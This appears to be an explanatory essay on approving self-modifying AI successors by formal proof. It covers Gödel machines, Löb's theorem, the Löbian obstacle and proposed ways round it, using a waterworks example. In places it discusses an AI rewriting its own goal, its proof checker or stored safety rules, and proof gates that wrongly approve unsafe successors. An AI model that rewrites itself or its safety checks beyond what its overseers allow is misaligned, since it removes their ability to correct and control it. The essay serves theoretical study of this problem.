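# Self-trust or specification: what would stop an AI from approving its successors by proof?

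## What does it mean for a machine to approve its successor by proof?

A self-modifying AI system can rewrite its own code or build another program to take over its work. One proposal for keeping such a system safe is to let it make a change only when it has a mathematical proof that the change is safe. Would the obstacle to approving successors this way be a limit on how far the system can trust its own logic, or the difficulty of defining "safe" mathematically and connecting that definition to the world?

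The proposal centres on a proof gate, which admits a change only when a proof checker accepts a proof that the change meets a stated condition. Suppose a program runs a waterworks, and part of it proposes a new rule for a pump. The gate already holds a written condition, such as that the water in the tank never rises above nine metres. The proposer must submit a proof that the new rule meets this condition, and the checker, a small separate program, goes through the proof line by line. If every line is valid, the new rule replaces the old one. If a line fails or no proof arrives, the old rule stays. In this example the new rule is the successor, a term that covers any program or agent that would replace the present one or that the present one would build.

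The proposer can be as clever and as untrustworthy as you like, because the checker looks only at what it hands over. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, build their model of a self-improving agent around this split. A "suggester" offers an action together with a proof, and the agent takes the action only if the proof checks out. Otherwise it does whatever a default policy prescribes. The statement to prove is

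EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default action),

which means that after observation o, the expected utility of the proposed action a is at least as high as that of the default. The default can be as dull as doing nothing. Installing a successor counts as one more action, so the same test covers it.

Engineers normally rely on testing, and the usual reason for requiring proof instead is that small risks add up over a long chain of changes. If each change carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, a system that changes itself a thousand times has about a 37% chance of avoiding one. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) aims to avoid this build-up. A proof is as strong as its axioms, and if the axioms are true, the thousandth proof is no riskier than the first. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff make this argument for changes inside a computer chip, where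 events are close to deterministic, and don't extend it to everything an AI might do.

### The logic underneath

A formal system consists of a fixed language, a list of starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe zero, the step from one number to the next, addition and multiplication. A proof is a finite list of statements in which each line either is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. For example, "no water flows" follows from "if the valve is shut, no water flows" and "the valve is shut".

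A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A system that proved both "the tank is full" and "the tank is not full" would be inconsistent, and in ordinary logic a single contradiction is enough to prove any statement. A gate that relied on such a system would be useless, because any successor could pass it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) points out that an agent with an inconsistent theory can prove that any action achieves its goal.

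A sound system proves only true statements, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. If we add the axiom "this tank never leaks" to the description of a tank that leaks, the resulting system can still be consistent, but it is unsound because it will prove false theorems about tomorrow's water level. A gate that used this system would approve bad pump rules on the basis of valid proofs.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof's conclusion to be true: the axioms, the checker, the compiler, and the hardware. Designers try to keep it small. In Lean, a widely used language for writing and checking proofs, a small program called the kernel checks each proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the tools that search for proofs stay outside the trusted base because the kernel checks whatever they produce. But anyone who relies on a proof about a program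 to hold for the compiled version that runs must also trust the compiler.

Even a small proof-checking kernel can contain errors. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a bug, fixed in July 2026, that let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. It was discovered after a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about halving and tripling whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers had a fix out an hour after they received the report. Even with such a fast response, a self-modifying system might have replaced itself several times before the fix was out.

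### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out the first full design of a system that rewrites itself by proof. The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about its own proofs.

The machine starts with two programs running side by side. The first interacts with the world. It can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and it acts without proving anything. The second searches for proofs by working through pairs, each consisting of a candidate program and an attempted proof about it. Its axioms describe the hardware instruction by instruction, the machine's initial software, whatever the designers know about the environment, the rules of probability, and the goal. The goal is a utility function u, typically the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life.

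Before it may rewrite itself, the machine has to prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. In simplified notation:

u(switch to the new program at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

A built-in instruction, the machine's only way to rewrite itself, tests whether the last line of the current proof has this form. If it does, and t₁ has not passed, the instruction flips a single bit and transfers control to the new program.

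The right-hand side of that inequality is the utility of not switching, which includes continuing to search for something better. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now beats waiting for any alternative the search might find later. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent. A relaxed version replaces > with ≥, so that the machine may change itself once it can prove that the change makes things no worse. The machine never has to calculate either utility, only to determine which is larger. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove that this is worth the brief time it takes to install, whatever the machine's lifetime reward turns out to be.

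The new program may overwrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher, the axioms and u itself, as long as the old u ranks the change higher. Schmidhuber thinks this condition is enough to stop a machine from swapping its goal for a bogus one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that some sequence of rewrites can reach any safety rule stored in rewritable code, along with the code that enforces it, so a rule that must hold unconditionally has to be enforced from outside the program. I think both can be right. A Gödel machine keeps its goal for as long as keeping it scores best by that goal, which is a strong tendency but not a guarantee.

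### What the gate needs

The target theorem is about utility, not safety, so whether a Gödel machine is safe depends on what its designers put into the utility function u and the axioms, and on whether the proofs can be relied on. Approving a successor by proof requires four things.

Approving a successor by proof requires trust in the reasoning behind the proof. For an existing proof, this means trusting that the axioms are sound and the proof checker works. If the successor will itself act on proofs, the present system must also trust proofs that nobody has written yet. Self-trust is a system's ability to prove that anything it proves, or that a successor with the same logic proves, is true.

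Approval by proof needs a specification, the formal condition that a successor must provably meet. The proof checker does not help in choosing one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. The specification gap is the difference between the formal condition and what people mean by a safe modification. In the waterworks, "never above nine metres" is a reasonable condition, but a pump rule can meet it by leaving the town without water.

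A proof about water levels needs a model of the environment, because it has to start from some assumption about how water gets in and out. The model gap is the difference between that model and the real environment. Hibbard argues that an agent's proofs about the world depend on assumed probabilities, including the probability that its own memory is reliable, and concludes that such proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. That seems right about the premises, but it understates the benefit of checking the reasoning from premises to conclusion, which rules out mistakes that might go unnoticed in a long informal calculation.

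The machine also needs a proof that somebody or something can find. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this sort that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must therefore ignore improvements it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. Some later designs do not require proof. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept statistical evidence of improvement instead, on the grounds that formal proofs are hard to get for learning systems that engineers judge on noisy data. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark tests.

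Several of these needs can fail at once, and writers may then blame the one they work on. A difficulty is the binding constraint if removing it, while leaving the others as they are, would change which successors the gate rightly approves. If the waterworks has no specification, a faster proof searcher changes nothing because there is nothing to prove, so the specification is the binding constraint. If two needs fail and fixing either alone would achieve nothing, no single constraint binds.

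### Two ways to fail

A gate can go wrong by refusing a successor that is in fact safe. Call that a stall. Or it can accept a successor that is in fact unsafe, although the proof is valid. Call that a false approval. (An error in the checker is a third kind of trouble, since the proof is then not valid at all.)

A gate that rejects everything never gives a false approval, so Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, also requires a gate to keep accepting safe changes. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and TPRₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Over an endless run, the δₙ must add up to a finite total, which bounds the risk, and the TPRₙ must add up to infinity, so that improvement continues. These requirements conflict for gates that use a change's features to guess whether it is safe. Scrivens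 calculates that over a million steps, with the δₙ adding up to at most 1, the best such gate accepts about 87 good changes, while a gate that verifies safety accepts roughly 500,000.

That comparison slightly overstates how reliable proof is. Scrivens defines a sound verification gate as one that accepts only changes that are actually safe, so it has no false approvals by definition. A real gate establishes only that a change meets the formal condition in the formal model. It can therefore approve an unsafe change that has a valid proof, because of either the specification gap or the model gap.

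Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no fully general gate can avoid both failures if it must always finish and give an answer. Suppose the present program outputs 0, and outputting 1 counts as an improvement. A candidate successor contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the candidate's own code. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0 and is no improvement; if the gate refuses, the candidate outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is wrong either way. A proof gate with sound axioms refuses, because accepting would require a proof of something false. It therefore blocks a successor that an outsider can see is better.

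I think this matters little for ordinary engineering, since few pump controllers contain a copy of the system that inspects them. Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantees hold again when the gate scores candidates over a limited running time and chooses from a finite list. But these guarantees cover only the limited score, and they construct a chain of updates in which that score rises at every step while true performance falls.

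Stalls can also have a more mundane cause, a limit on proof complexity. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes a system that must attach a safety proof before it acts, so it cannot take safe actions whose proofs exceed that limit.

A difficulty can "stop" approval in two ways. It can stall the gate so that a safe successor is never approved, as a missing specification does. It can also make approval worthless because the gate approves successors it should refuse, as a wrong specification does. People who disagree about which difficulty matters most are sometimes talking about different failures.

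### Four successors

The answer may also depend on what the machine is asked to approve. Four cases, all set in the waterworks, cover much of the range.

The routine swap replaces one sorting algorithm with a faster one. The program sorts its sensor readings with bubble sort, which passes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order. The successor uses merge sort, which splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. Both return the same sorted list, but on a million readings bubble sort may need about half a trillion comparisons and merge sort about twenty million. The rest of the program stays the same.

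The fixed controller is a new rule for the water-tank pump. It switches the pump on when the water level falls below one mark and off when the level rises above another. The rule reads a sensor and drives a motor. It does not prove anything, and it never changes after installation.

The proving successor is a new version of the whole managing program, with its own proof gate. It will choose actions and approve further changes based on proofs it has not yet found, in the same formal system that the present program uses. The present program can read the successor's code but not those future proofs, which is why Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, is relevant here.

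The learned successor is a large neural network that would take over running the waterworks. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that a training process adjusted using examples. Its engineers wrote the training process, but nobody wrote down the rule that the network follows.

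## Where does Löb's theorem block approval, and where does it not?

Because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, a program may be unable to show that its successor's future proofs will lead to good results, even if it finds no fault in the successor's code.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and a number can encode any such string, so T can reason about proofs, including its own, by reasoning about numbers. "T ⊢ A" is a statement about T, made from outside T, that T proves A. "□A" is a sentence in T's own language meaning that a proof of A in T exists.

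The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the theorem to a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952: what can we conclude about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability? Gödel had dealt with the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, which has no proof and is therefore true. Löb's answer covers far more than Henkin's sentence. In words, a system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only if it can already prove A. In symbols:

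if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

If Peano arithmetic has no proof of a conjecture, it also has no proof that "if Peano arithmetic proves this conjecture, then the conjecture is true." This is surprising because everything Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is in fact true.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where A is an absurdity such as 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. So T can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1.

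The proof of Löb's theorem needs three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. When T has a proof, T can also confirm that the proof exists, by checking it line by line.
- T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Anyone who has a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A can join them into a proof of B, and T can prove that this always works.
- T ⊢ □A → □□A. T can prove that whenever a proof of A exists, so does a proof that A is provable.

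It also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma, a method for building sentences that refer to themselves. The lemma supplies a sentence L that in effect means "if this sentence is provable, then A".

Now assume that T proves □A → A. Each line below is something that T can then prove.

1. □A → A. This is the assumption: for the one statement A, provability guarantees truth.
2. L ↔ (□L → A). The diagonal lemma provides this sentence for any A we like.
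3. □(L → (□L → A)). T has proved line 2, so it can prove that the left-to-right half of line 2 is provable.
4. □L → □(□L → A). The □ distributes over the first arrow in line 3.
5. □L → (□□L → □A). The □ distributes again, over the arrow inside the bracket.
6. □L → □□L. If L has a proof, T can prove that it has one.
7. □L → □A. Line 6 supplies the □□L that line 5 asks for. The assumption has played no part so far.
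8. □L → A. Line 7 leads from □L to □A, and the assumption in line 1 leads from □A to A.
9. L. Line 8 is exactly what L is equivalent to, by line 2.
10. □L. T has just proved L, so it can prove that L is provable.
11. A. Line 8 turns □L into A.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 8. That single step from "A is provable" to "A" is enough to produce a full proof of A, whatever A is about. If T allowed that step for every statement, it would prove every statement, including the false ones.

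Löb's theorem can also apply to belief and knowledge. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, reads □ as "the agent believes" or "the agent knows" and finds that the same eleven-line argument holds for any agent that can entertain self-referential sentences and whose beliefs obey the derivability conditions. Standard logics of knowledge have "whatever is known is true" as an axiom. If such a logic also allows self-referential sentences, it follows that the agent knows everything, including contradictions. So giving a machine "beliefs" in place of proofs does not avoid the problem if the beliefs follow the same rules.

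Real machines give up searching at some point, but Löb's theorem also has a version for searches with a cap on proof length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states this version, which goes back to work by Critch in 2019. Suppose a system can show, by one argument that covers every large cap k, that a certain claim about k is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then for every large enough k, such a proof exists. With a single fixed cap, T could in principle establish that if-then statement for any given claim by checking every proof shorter than, say, a million symbols, since there are only finitely many. It would either find a proof, and so have the claim itself, or confirm that there is none. But no computer could finish checking them all, and a parent that did would have done all of its successor's thinking in advance.

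### Why the parent has to vouch in general

Doing the successor's thinking in advance would defeat the purpose of building it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the early research on this problem took place, made this point a requirement, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, an agent has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are.

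The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its builders could not predict its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But according to *Vingean reflection*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, they had good reason to believe that its moves would tend towards winning, because they knew how it searched through possible continuations. In the formal theory, this limits how a parent may refer to its successor's actions. The parent can prove statements that begin "for every action the successor takes", but it cannot rely on a statement such as "at noon the successor will open valve 3".

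The principle is a guideline rather than a theorem, since a parent can predict a successor that is merely faster by running the same code slowly. But a program that manages a waterworks for ten years will face more combinations of demand, rainfall and broken parts than anyone could test beforehand, and the reason to install a better program is that it will handle them in ways the old one would not have found.

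### From the theorem to the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff derive the Löbian obstacle from these two ingredients. Their agent has a goal G and a theory T, and it takes an action b only if T proves b → G, meaning that if the agent takes b, G is achieved. Suppose the agent considers building a successor with the same goal, theory and rule. Building is also an action, so the agent needs a proof in T that building the successor leads to G.

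Part of that proof is easy. The parent reads the successor's code and sees that no motor moves until the checker has accepted a proof, so T proves:

for every action b, if the successor takes b, then □(b → G).

What the parent needs is the same statement without the □:

for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b → G.

The gap between them is the step from □(b → G) to b → G, from "T proves that this action achieves the goal" to "this action achieves the goal". Human engineers take this step without noticing because they believe that T is sound. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this step only for actions where it already proves b → G.

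That is no obstacle for an action that the parent has examined and found safe. But to take the step for every action at once, T would have to prove that every action achieves the goal. Fallenstein and Soares show that this leads to an absurd requirement in their model, where each proposed action must do at least as well as a default. The parent would have to prove that the successor's default is the worst action available. In the waterworks, it would have to prove that every possible command to the pump is safe, including one that runs it at full power until the tank overflows. No sound theory proves that, so the argument for the successor fails.

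The argument that persuades people to build such an agent is that it does no worse than the default, because it departs from the default only when it has a proof. Fallenstein and Soares note that the agent would like to use the same argument for its successor. People can use it because they trust T from outside. When Fallenstein and Soares give both the agent and its successor ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the agent's version of the argument fails.

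It is somewhat unclear how firmly Löb's theorem blocks approval. The theorem rules out one line of argument, the general inference from provability to truth, but some other kinds of argument succeed. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems, says only that it "seems impossible" for an agent to trust future selves to prove their actions safe without predicting which action they will take.

One of them requires the successor to submit every proof before it acts. The parent can then check the proof and conclude b → G directly, without appealing to soundness. The gate treats every proposal this way, and it works as long as the parent remains to do the checking. But the successor then only makes suggestions and has not taken over.

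Löb's theorem helps in another kind of argument. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that plays a game against another program whose code it can read, and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. When two FairBots play each other, a proof that both cooperate would cause both to cooperate, so "if it is provable, it is true" follows from the programs' code. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

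A parent can sometimes use the same trick. *a simple model of the loebstacle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, models an endless chain of agents that all use Peano arithmetic. Each can continue, quit or "explode". Continuing is best unless some later agent will explode, in which case quitting is better than continuing. Each agent goes through a fixed list of claims that a given action achieves at least a certain payoff, and takes the action in the first claim it can prove.

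The result then depends on the order of the list. Suppose a later agent starts with a claim about the wrong action. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every claim, including this one, and the agent would take the wrong action. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the earlier agent cannot rule this out. It quits, although its successor would not in fact have exploded. But if every agent's list starts with the right claim about continuing, a proof that they all continue would make them all continue, and by Löb's theorem that proof exists. The post considers this success fragile, since a single misplaced item on the list destroys it. The order in which a program searches for proofs is therefore a poor basis for the safety of something like a waterworks.

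### Which successors it reaches

Löb's theorem blocks approval when the parent has to infer φ from a statement about its successor of the form □φ ("φ is provable"). For many successors, the parent doesn't need to make this inference.

In the routine swap, merge sort replaces bubble sort, and the parent can prove by induction that merge sort is correct. A list with one reading is already sorted. If merge sort handles every list shorter than n readings, then given n readings it sorts the two halves correctly and repeatedly moves the smaller of the two front readings to the output. The output is in order and contains every reading exactly once. A collection of numbers has only one sorted order, so this is the same list that bubble sort would have returned. The proof uses facts about lists and comparisons, and none about provability.

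The swap is easy to approve because the gate checks only whether the new routine returns what the old one did. The rest of the program then makes the same decisions as before, so its behaviour is unchanged apart from the time it takes. If the gate instead required a new proof that the entire new program, including its own proof gate, will keep the water below nine metres, the parent would again have to show that future proofs can be trusted, and even a change of sorting algorithm would be blocked. This is why the agent Fallenstein and Soares describe fails to justify even obviously safe rewrites. It has to show that the rewritten agent, including its future proofs, does at least as well as a fixed default.

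For the fixed controller, the parent has to prove something about the world, or at least about a model of it. Suppose the water rises by at most one centimetre a second while the pump runs and not at all while it is off. The rule reads the level once a second and switches the pump off whenever the level is above eight metres. If a reading is eight metres or less, the level can reach at most 8.01 metres by the next reading. If it is between 8 and 8.01 metres, the pump is off and the level cannot rise. By induction, a level that starts at or below 8.01 metres never exceeds 8.01 metres, so the water always stays below nine metres. A real pump might not stop that promptly, but that is a doubt about the model rather than a problem of self-trust.

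The parent does not know what the readings will be, but the proof covers every possible sequence of them. The Löbian obstacle arises only when the parent can justify a successor's actions solely through the successor's own proofs. Ignorance of the future is not enough to cause it, and neither is a statement about "every action".

Löb's theorem does not block approval of a learned successor either. A neural network turns sensor readings into motor commands by a long series of multiplications and additions, so a statement about those commands is a statement about arithmetic. That statement may be hopelessly hard to formulate or prove, but not because of Löb's theorem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* applies the Löbian obstacle more broadly, listing it among the formal barriers to recursive self-improvement on the grounds that a consistent system cannot prove its own soundness and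 so cannot fully certify a "structural successor". This is right for a successor that acts on proofs in the same system. But a parent does not need to prove its own soundness to certify a network, unless the network will itself act on proofs, for instance because a proof checker stands between its outputs and the motors.

That leaves the proving successor, and even here the obstacle depends on two details. The first is the strength of the successor's logic. ZFC proves that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true, so a parent that reasons in ZFC can vouch for a successor that reasons in Peano arithmetic, but the successor's logic is then weaker than the parent's. The second is whether the condition concerns the successor's code or the outcomes of its actions. The parent can establish from the code that the successor never moves a motor without a checked proof, in much the same way as the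 bound on the water level. It needs the step that Löb's theorem forbids only to conclude that the water will therefore stay below nine metres.

All of this assumes that the parent requires proof. MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends the setting as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although Armstrong did not show that such agents can approve their successors.

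### A stall, whatever the goal

When Löb's theorem blocks a proof, the gate rejects the new program. The waterworks keeps its old program and loses whatever the new one would have gained, which could be a great deal if the old program is coping badly with a drought. But Löb's theorem never supplies a proof of a false statement, so in a sound system it can stall approval but can't cause the gate to approve an unsafe program.

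A careless attempt to give T self-trust can lead to false approvals. A designer might add an axiom to T so that the enlarged system asserts that all its own theorems are true. By Löb's theorem, that system then proves everything, and the gate will accept any successor. Fallenstein and Soares describe two dangers as sides of one coin: a system may be too weak to approve good changes, or so strong that it approves terrible ones.

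The stall also differs from the one Moser and colleagues derive from undecidability. Their result is close to Rice's theorem, which rules out any procedure that always finishes and correctly decides a non-trivial question about what programs do. It concerns a gate that must judge every candidate correctly, even one built to contradict the gate's verdict. They also show that a randomised gate cannot keep its chance of error to a third or less on every candidate. Under the Löbian obstacle, the general argument fails even when the successor is honest, correctly written and almost identical to its parent, and the search for a proof can run for ever.

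The derivation does not depend on what the goal is. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff leave the goal, G, as an undefined symbol, and no step uses its content. The parent would get stuck at the same line whether G were a careful account of a safe water supply or "the tank overflows every night". The obstacle therefore doesn't help a designer write G. A designer who found a way past it would have a machine that could approve successors, but somebody would still have to define the goal.

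## What do the known ways round the self-trust barrier cost?

Logicians and computer scientists have found several ways for a parent to approve a successor that acts on proofs. Each involves a trade-off, and most also depend on an assumption that the parent cannot prove.

### Theories that step down

Löb's theorem stops a sound theory from vouching for itself, but not from vouching for a weaker one. The simplest repair, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, builds a ladder of theories on this fact. Let T₀ be the set theory ZFC. T₁ is T₀ plus, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on:

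Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + (□ₙφ → φ) for every φ,

where □ₙφ means that Tₙ proves φ. A parent that reasons in Tₙ₊₁ can go from "my successor has a proof" to "it is true", provided the successor reasons in Tₙ.

Suppose the program at the waterworks starts in T₅ and replaces itself once a year. The first version can prove that its successor will give a command only with a proof in T₄ that the command is safe. T₅ contains the axiom that whatever T₄ proves is true, so the first version can also prove that all those commands will be safe, and it approves the successor. The second version reasons in T₄ and approves a third in T₃. After five replacements the program reasons in T₀, which is ZFC with no axioms about anyone's proofs. In the sixth year a better version becomes available that also reasons in ZFC. To approve it by the same argument, the program would have to prove in ZFC that whatever ZFC proves is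 true, which Löb's theorem rules out. The gate rejects the better version, and the town keeps the sixth program until somebody replaces it by hand.

The levels run out wherever the designer starts, because logicians index them by ordinals and every descending sequence of ordinals ends. The designer can still allow for many replacements. T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ is about as easy to write down as T₅, and some starting points lie above all the finite levels, so the machine can drop to any finite level at the first replacement. The lost logical strength hardly matters for a pump, since the water level does not depend on whether ZFC is consistent. The limited supply of levels is more of a nuisance, because a trivial improvement to a proving successor uses up a level just as a large one does.

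The ladder also needs the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which Fallenstein and Soares add to ZFC to show that every Tₙ is consistent. Such a cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach by combining smaller sets or collecting all their subsets. Set theorists use this assumption routinely, but ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove it.

Stepping down does not fully solve the problem for the Gödel machine, which must prove that switching is strictly better than not switching. The machine cannot rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. If the system were inconsistent, a machine that did not switch might later "prove" that any action was worthwhile, and might by luck pick the best one. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine therefore cannot prove that switching is better.

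### Why an endless chain is dangerous

If every theory in an endless sequence proves the next one sound, an agent relying on those theories can put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with a story they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It reasons: "If I don't press the button today, then tomorrow either I will press it, or I will have a proof that it gets pressed later. Either way it gets pressed, so I can leave it for now." It reasons the same way every day, so nobody ever presses the button.

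This argument applies to any agent with enough trust in its successor's reasoning about what will eventually happen. An infinite sequence of theories, each proving that whatever the next one proves is true, would supply that trust, but every theory in the sequence would prove something false. An agent that reasons in plain ZFC lacks this trust, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. A repair that removes the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

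Fallenstein found an endless sequence that does avoid it. Every theory in the sequence is sound, and each proves that the next is right about claims of the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds at t", where a computer can check each t separately. "The tank never overflows" is such a claim if a computer can simulate the environment, because an overflow would happen at a definite time. "The tank is eventually refilled" is not, because we could never be certain at any given time that it had failed. The result extends to an agent that maximises a total of discounted future rewards, if the rewards and discounts are computable. The rewards still to come after any given time can add at most a known amount, which shrinks as time passes, so a computer can test a claim about the total by checking longer and longer stretches of time.

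This seems a mild restriction for a safety condition. A designer who wants refilling can usually set a deadline for it, such as "within a day of the level falling below two metres", which makes the condition checkable.

### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's construction called parametric polymorphism lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. The theory T contains a symbol κ for a whole number that no axiom pins down, and this axiom about its own proofs:

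if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Anything T proves about κ is thus true with κ lowered by one. Trying values for κ shows that this doesn't make T inconsistent. If κ is 0, the axiom is trivially true. If all the axioms are true when κ is 7, then so are all the theorems, which is what the axiom requires when κ is 8. The same argument works for every number. Löb's theorem does not apply because T never proves "if φ is provable, then φ" without the condition that κ is above zero, and T cannot prove that κ is above zero.

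If each agent acts only when T proves that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps, a parent can approve a successor with the same theory and rule. Installing the successor takes one step, which the parent can check is safe. The successor then acts only on proofs that κ more steps are safe. If κ is above zero, the axiom turns such a proof into a guarantee of κ − 1 safe steps, which together with the installation step makes κ. If κ is zero, there is nothing to show. The successor can approve another in the same way.

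According to a reply in the discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the agents never discover anything about κ, so the chain does not end with some later agent finding that κ has run out. The drawback is that the agents can prove only that the tank does not overflow for κ steps, and they have no idea how many steps that is. An outsider who sees that T's theorems hold for every value of κ can conclude that the tank never overflows.

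Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, applied the idea in working software. HOL, or higher-order logic, is the logic of several established proof checkers and can express statements about arbitrary functions and properties. They used a copy of HOL formalised inside the HOL4 proof checker, so that they could reason in the outer HOL about what the inner one proves. An existing theorem showed that whatever the inner HOL proves is true in every model, meaning every interpretation of its symbols that satisfies the axioms. Their software builds a particular model in which inner statements have the same meaning as their outer counterparts. Together, the theorem and the model give "if the inner HOL proves φ, then φ". Building the model requires a very large set, which they obtain by assuming a strongly inaccessible cardinal.

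Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the part that handles replacements. If the designers forbid changes to that part, they need to establish the soundness of its checker and logic only once. If they allow changes, every version has to vouch for the next. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates, and let LCA(t) mean roughly that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Fallenstein and Kumar's software derives this principle:

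if the inner HOL proves "for all t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)", then for all t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

Trusting the proof requires one extra cardinal. But moving from the first version, v₀, to its replacement uses up one update, so a proof of Safe(t + 1, v₀) needs only Safe(t, v) for each permitted v. The two shifts cancel, leaving "LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t + 1, v₀)", which has the form the system started with, so the next version can repeat the argument.

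The approach still assumes that LCA(t) holds for every t. A Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinity, would guarantee this, so the designers can justify the whole chain by adopting one strong axiom at the start. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reasoning and left its use in an actual self-modifying system to future work.

### Acting on something weaker than truth

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, keeps a single theory and changes what the parent concludes from a proof. A statement is "assertible" if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Write W(A) for "A is assertible". Weaver's axioms include

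A → W(A),

but not W(A) → A. The second would certify all justifications at once, including any that relied on it, and Weaver rejects it as circular. Other axioms let W pass through "and", "or" and "for every number". The system also gives up the law that every statement is either true or false where the statement involves W.

A system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is assertible, because its axioms are assertible and each proof step preserves assertibility. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, since the conclusion is W(A), meaning "A is assertible", rather than A itself. Weaver then adds a rule that whenever A would permit an action, W(A) permits it too.

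Suppose the waterworks program has an assistant that only searches for proofs. The assistant reports a proof that opening a certain valve is safe, but the proof is too long for the program to check. In an ordinary theory, the program cannot use this report, even if it knows that the assistant never makes a mistake. Under Weaver's rule, it can conclude that "opening the valve is safe" is assertible, and open the valve.

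This is only as reliable as the base theory. Weaver proves that if the base theory is sound, the enlarged system never derives a false statement of arithmetic, or the claim that such a statement is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough. Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, but once W is added it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The step from a proof to an action, which the theory could not justify, is now part of the permission rule, and the designer has to vouch for it.

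The problem is harder when the successor acts for itself. Each hand-over adds another W, so the parent learns only that it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal will be achieved. Weaver allows the first agent to act when the goal is assertible κ₁ times over, the second when it is assertible κ₂ times over, and so on for ever, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease for ever, so these must be "nonstandard" numbers, which obey the axioms of arithmetic but lie beyond any number one could count to. The whole list of equations is consistent with the theory because no finite part of it contradicts the theory. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number, which would make the guarantee difficult to explain to a town council that relied on it for flood protection. Weaver also doubts that the problem has a standard solution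 as currently posed.

Ahrenbach proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle by relaxing the usual axioms. Ahrenbach also considers letting Löb's theorem hold for knowledge and avoiding contradiction by dropping the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, but acknowledges that this would need a philosophical defence.

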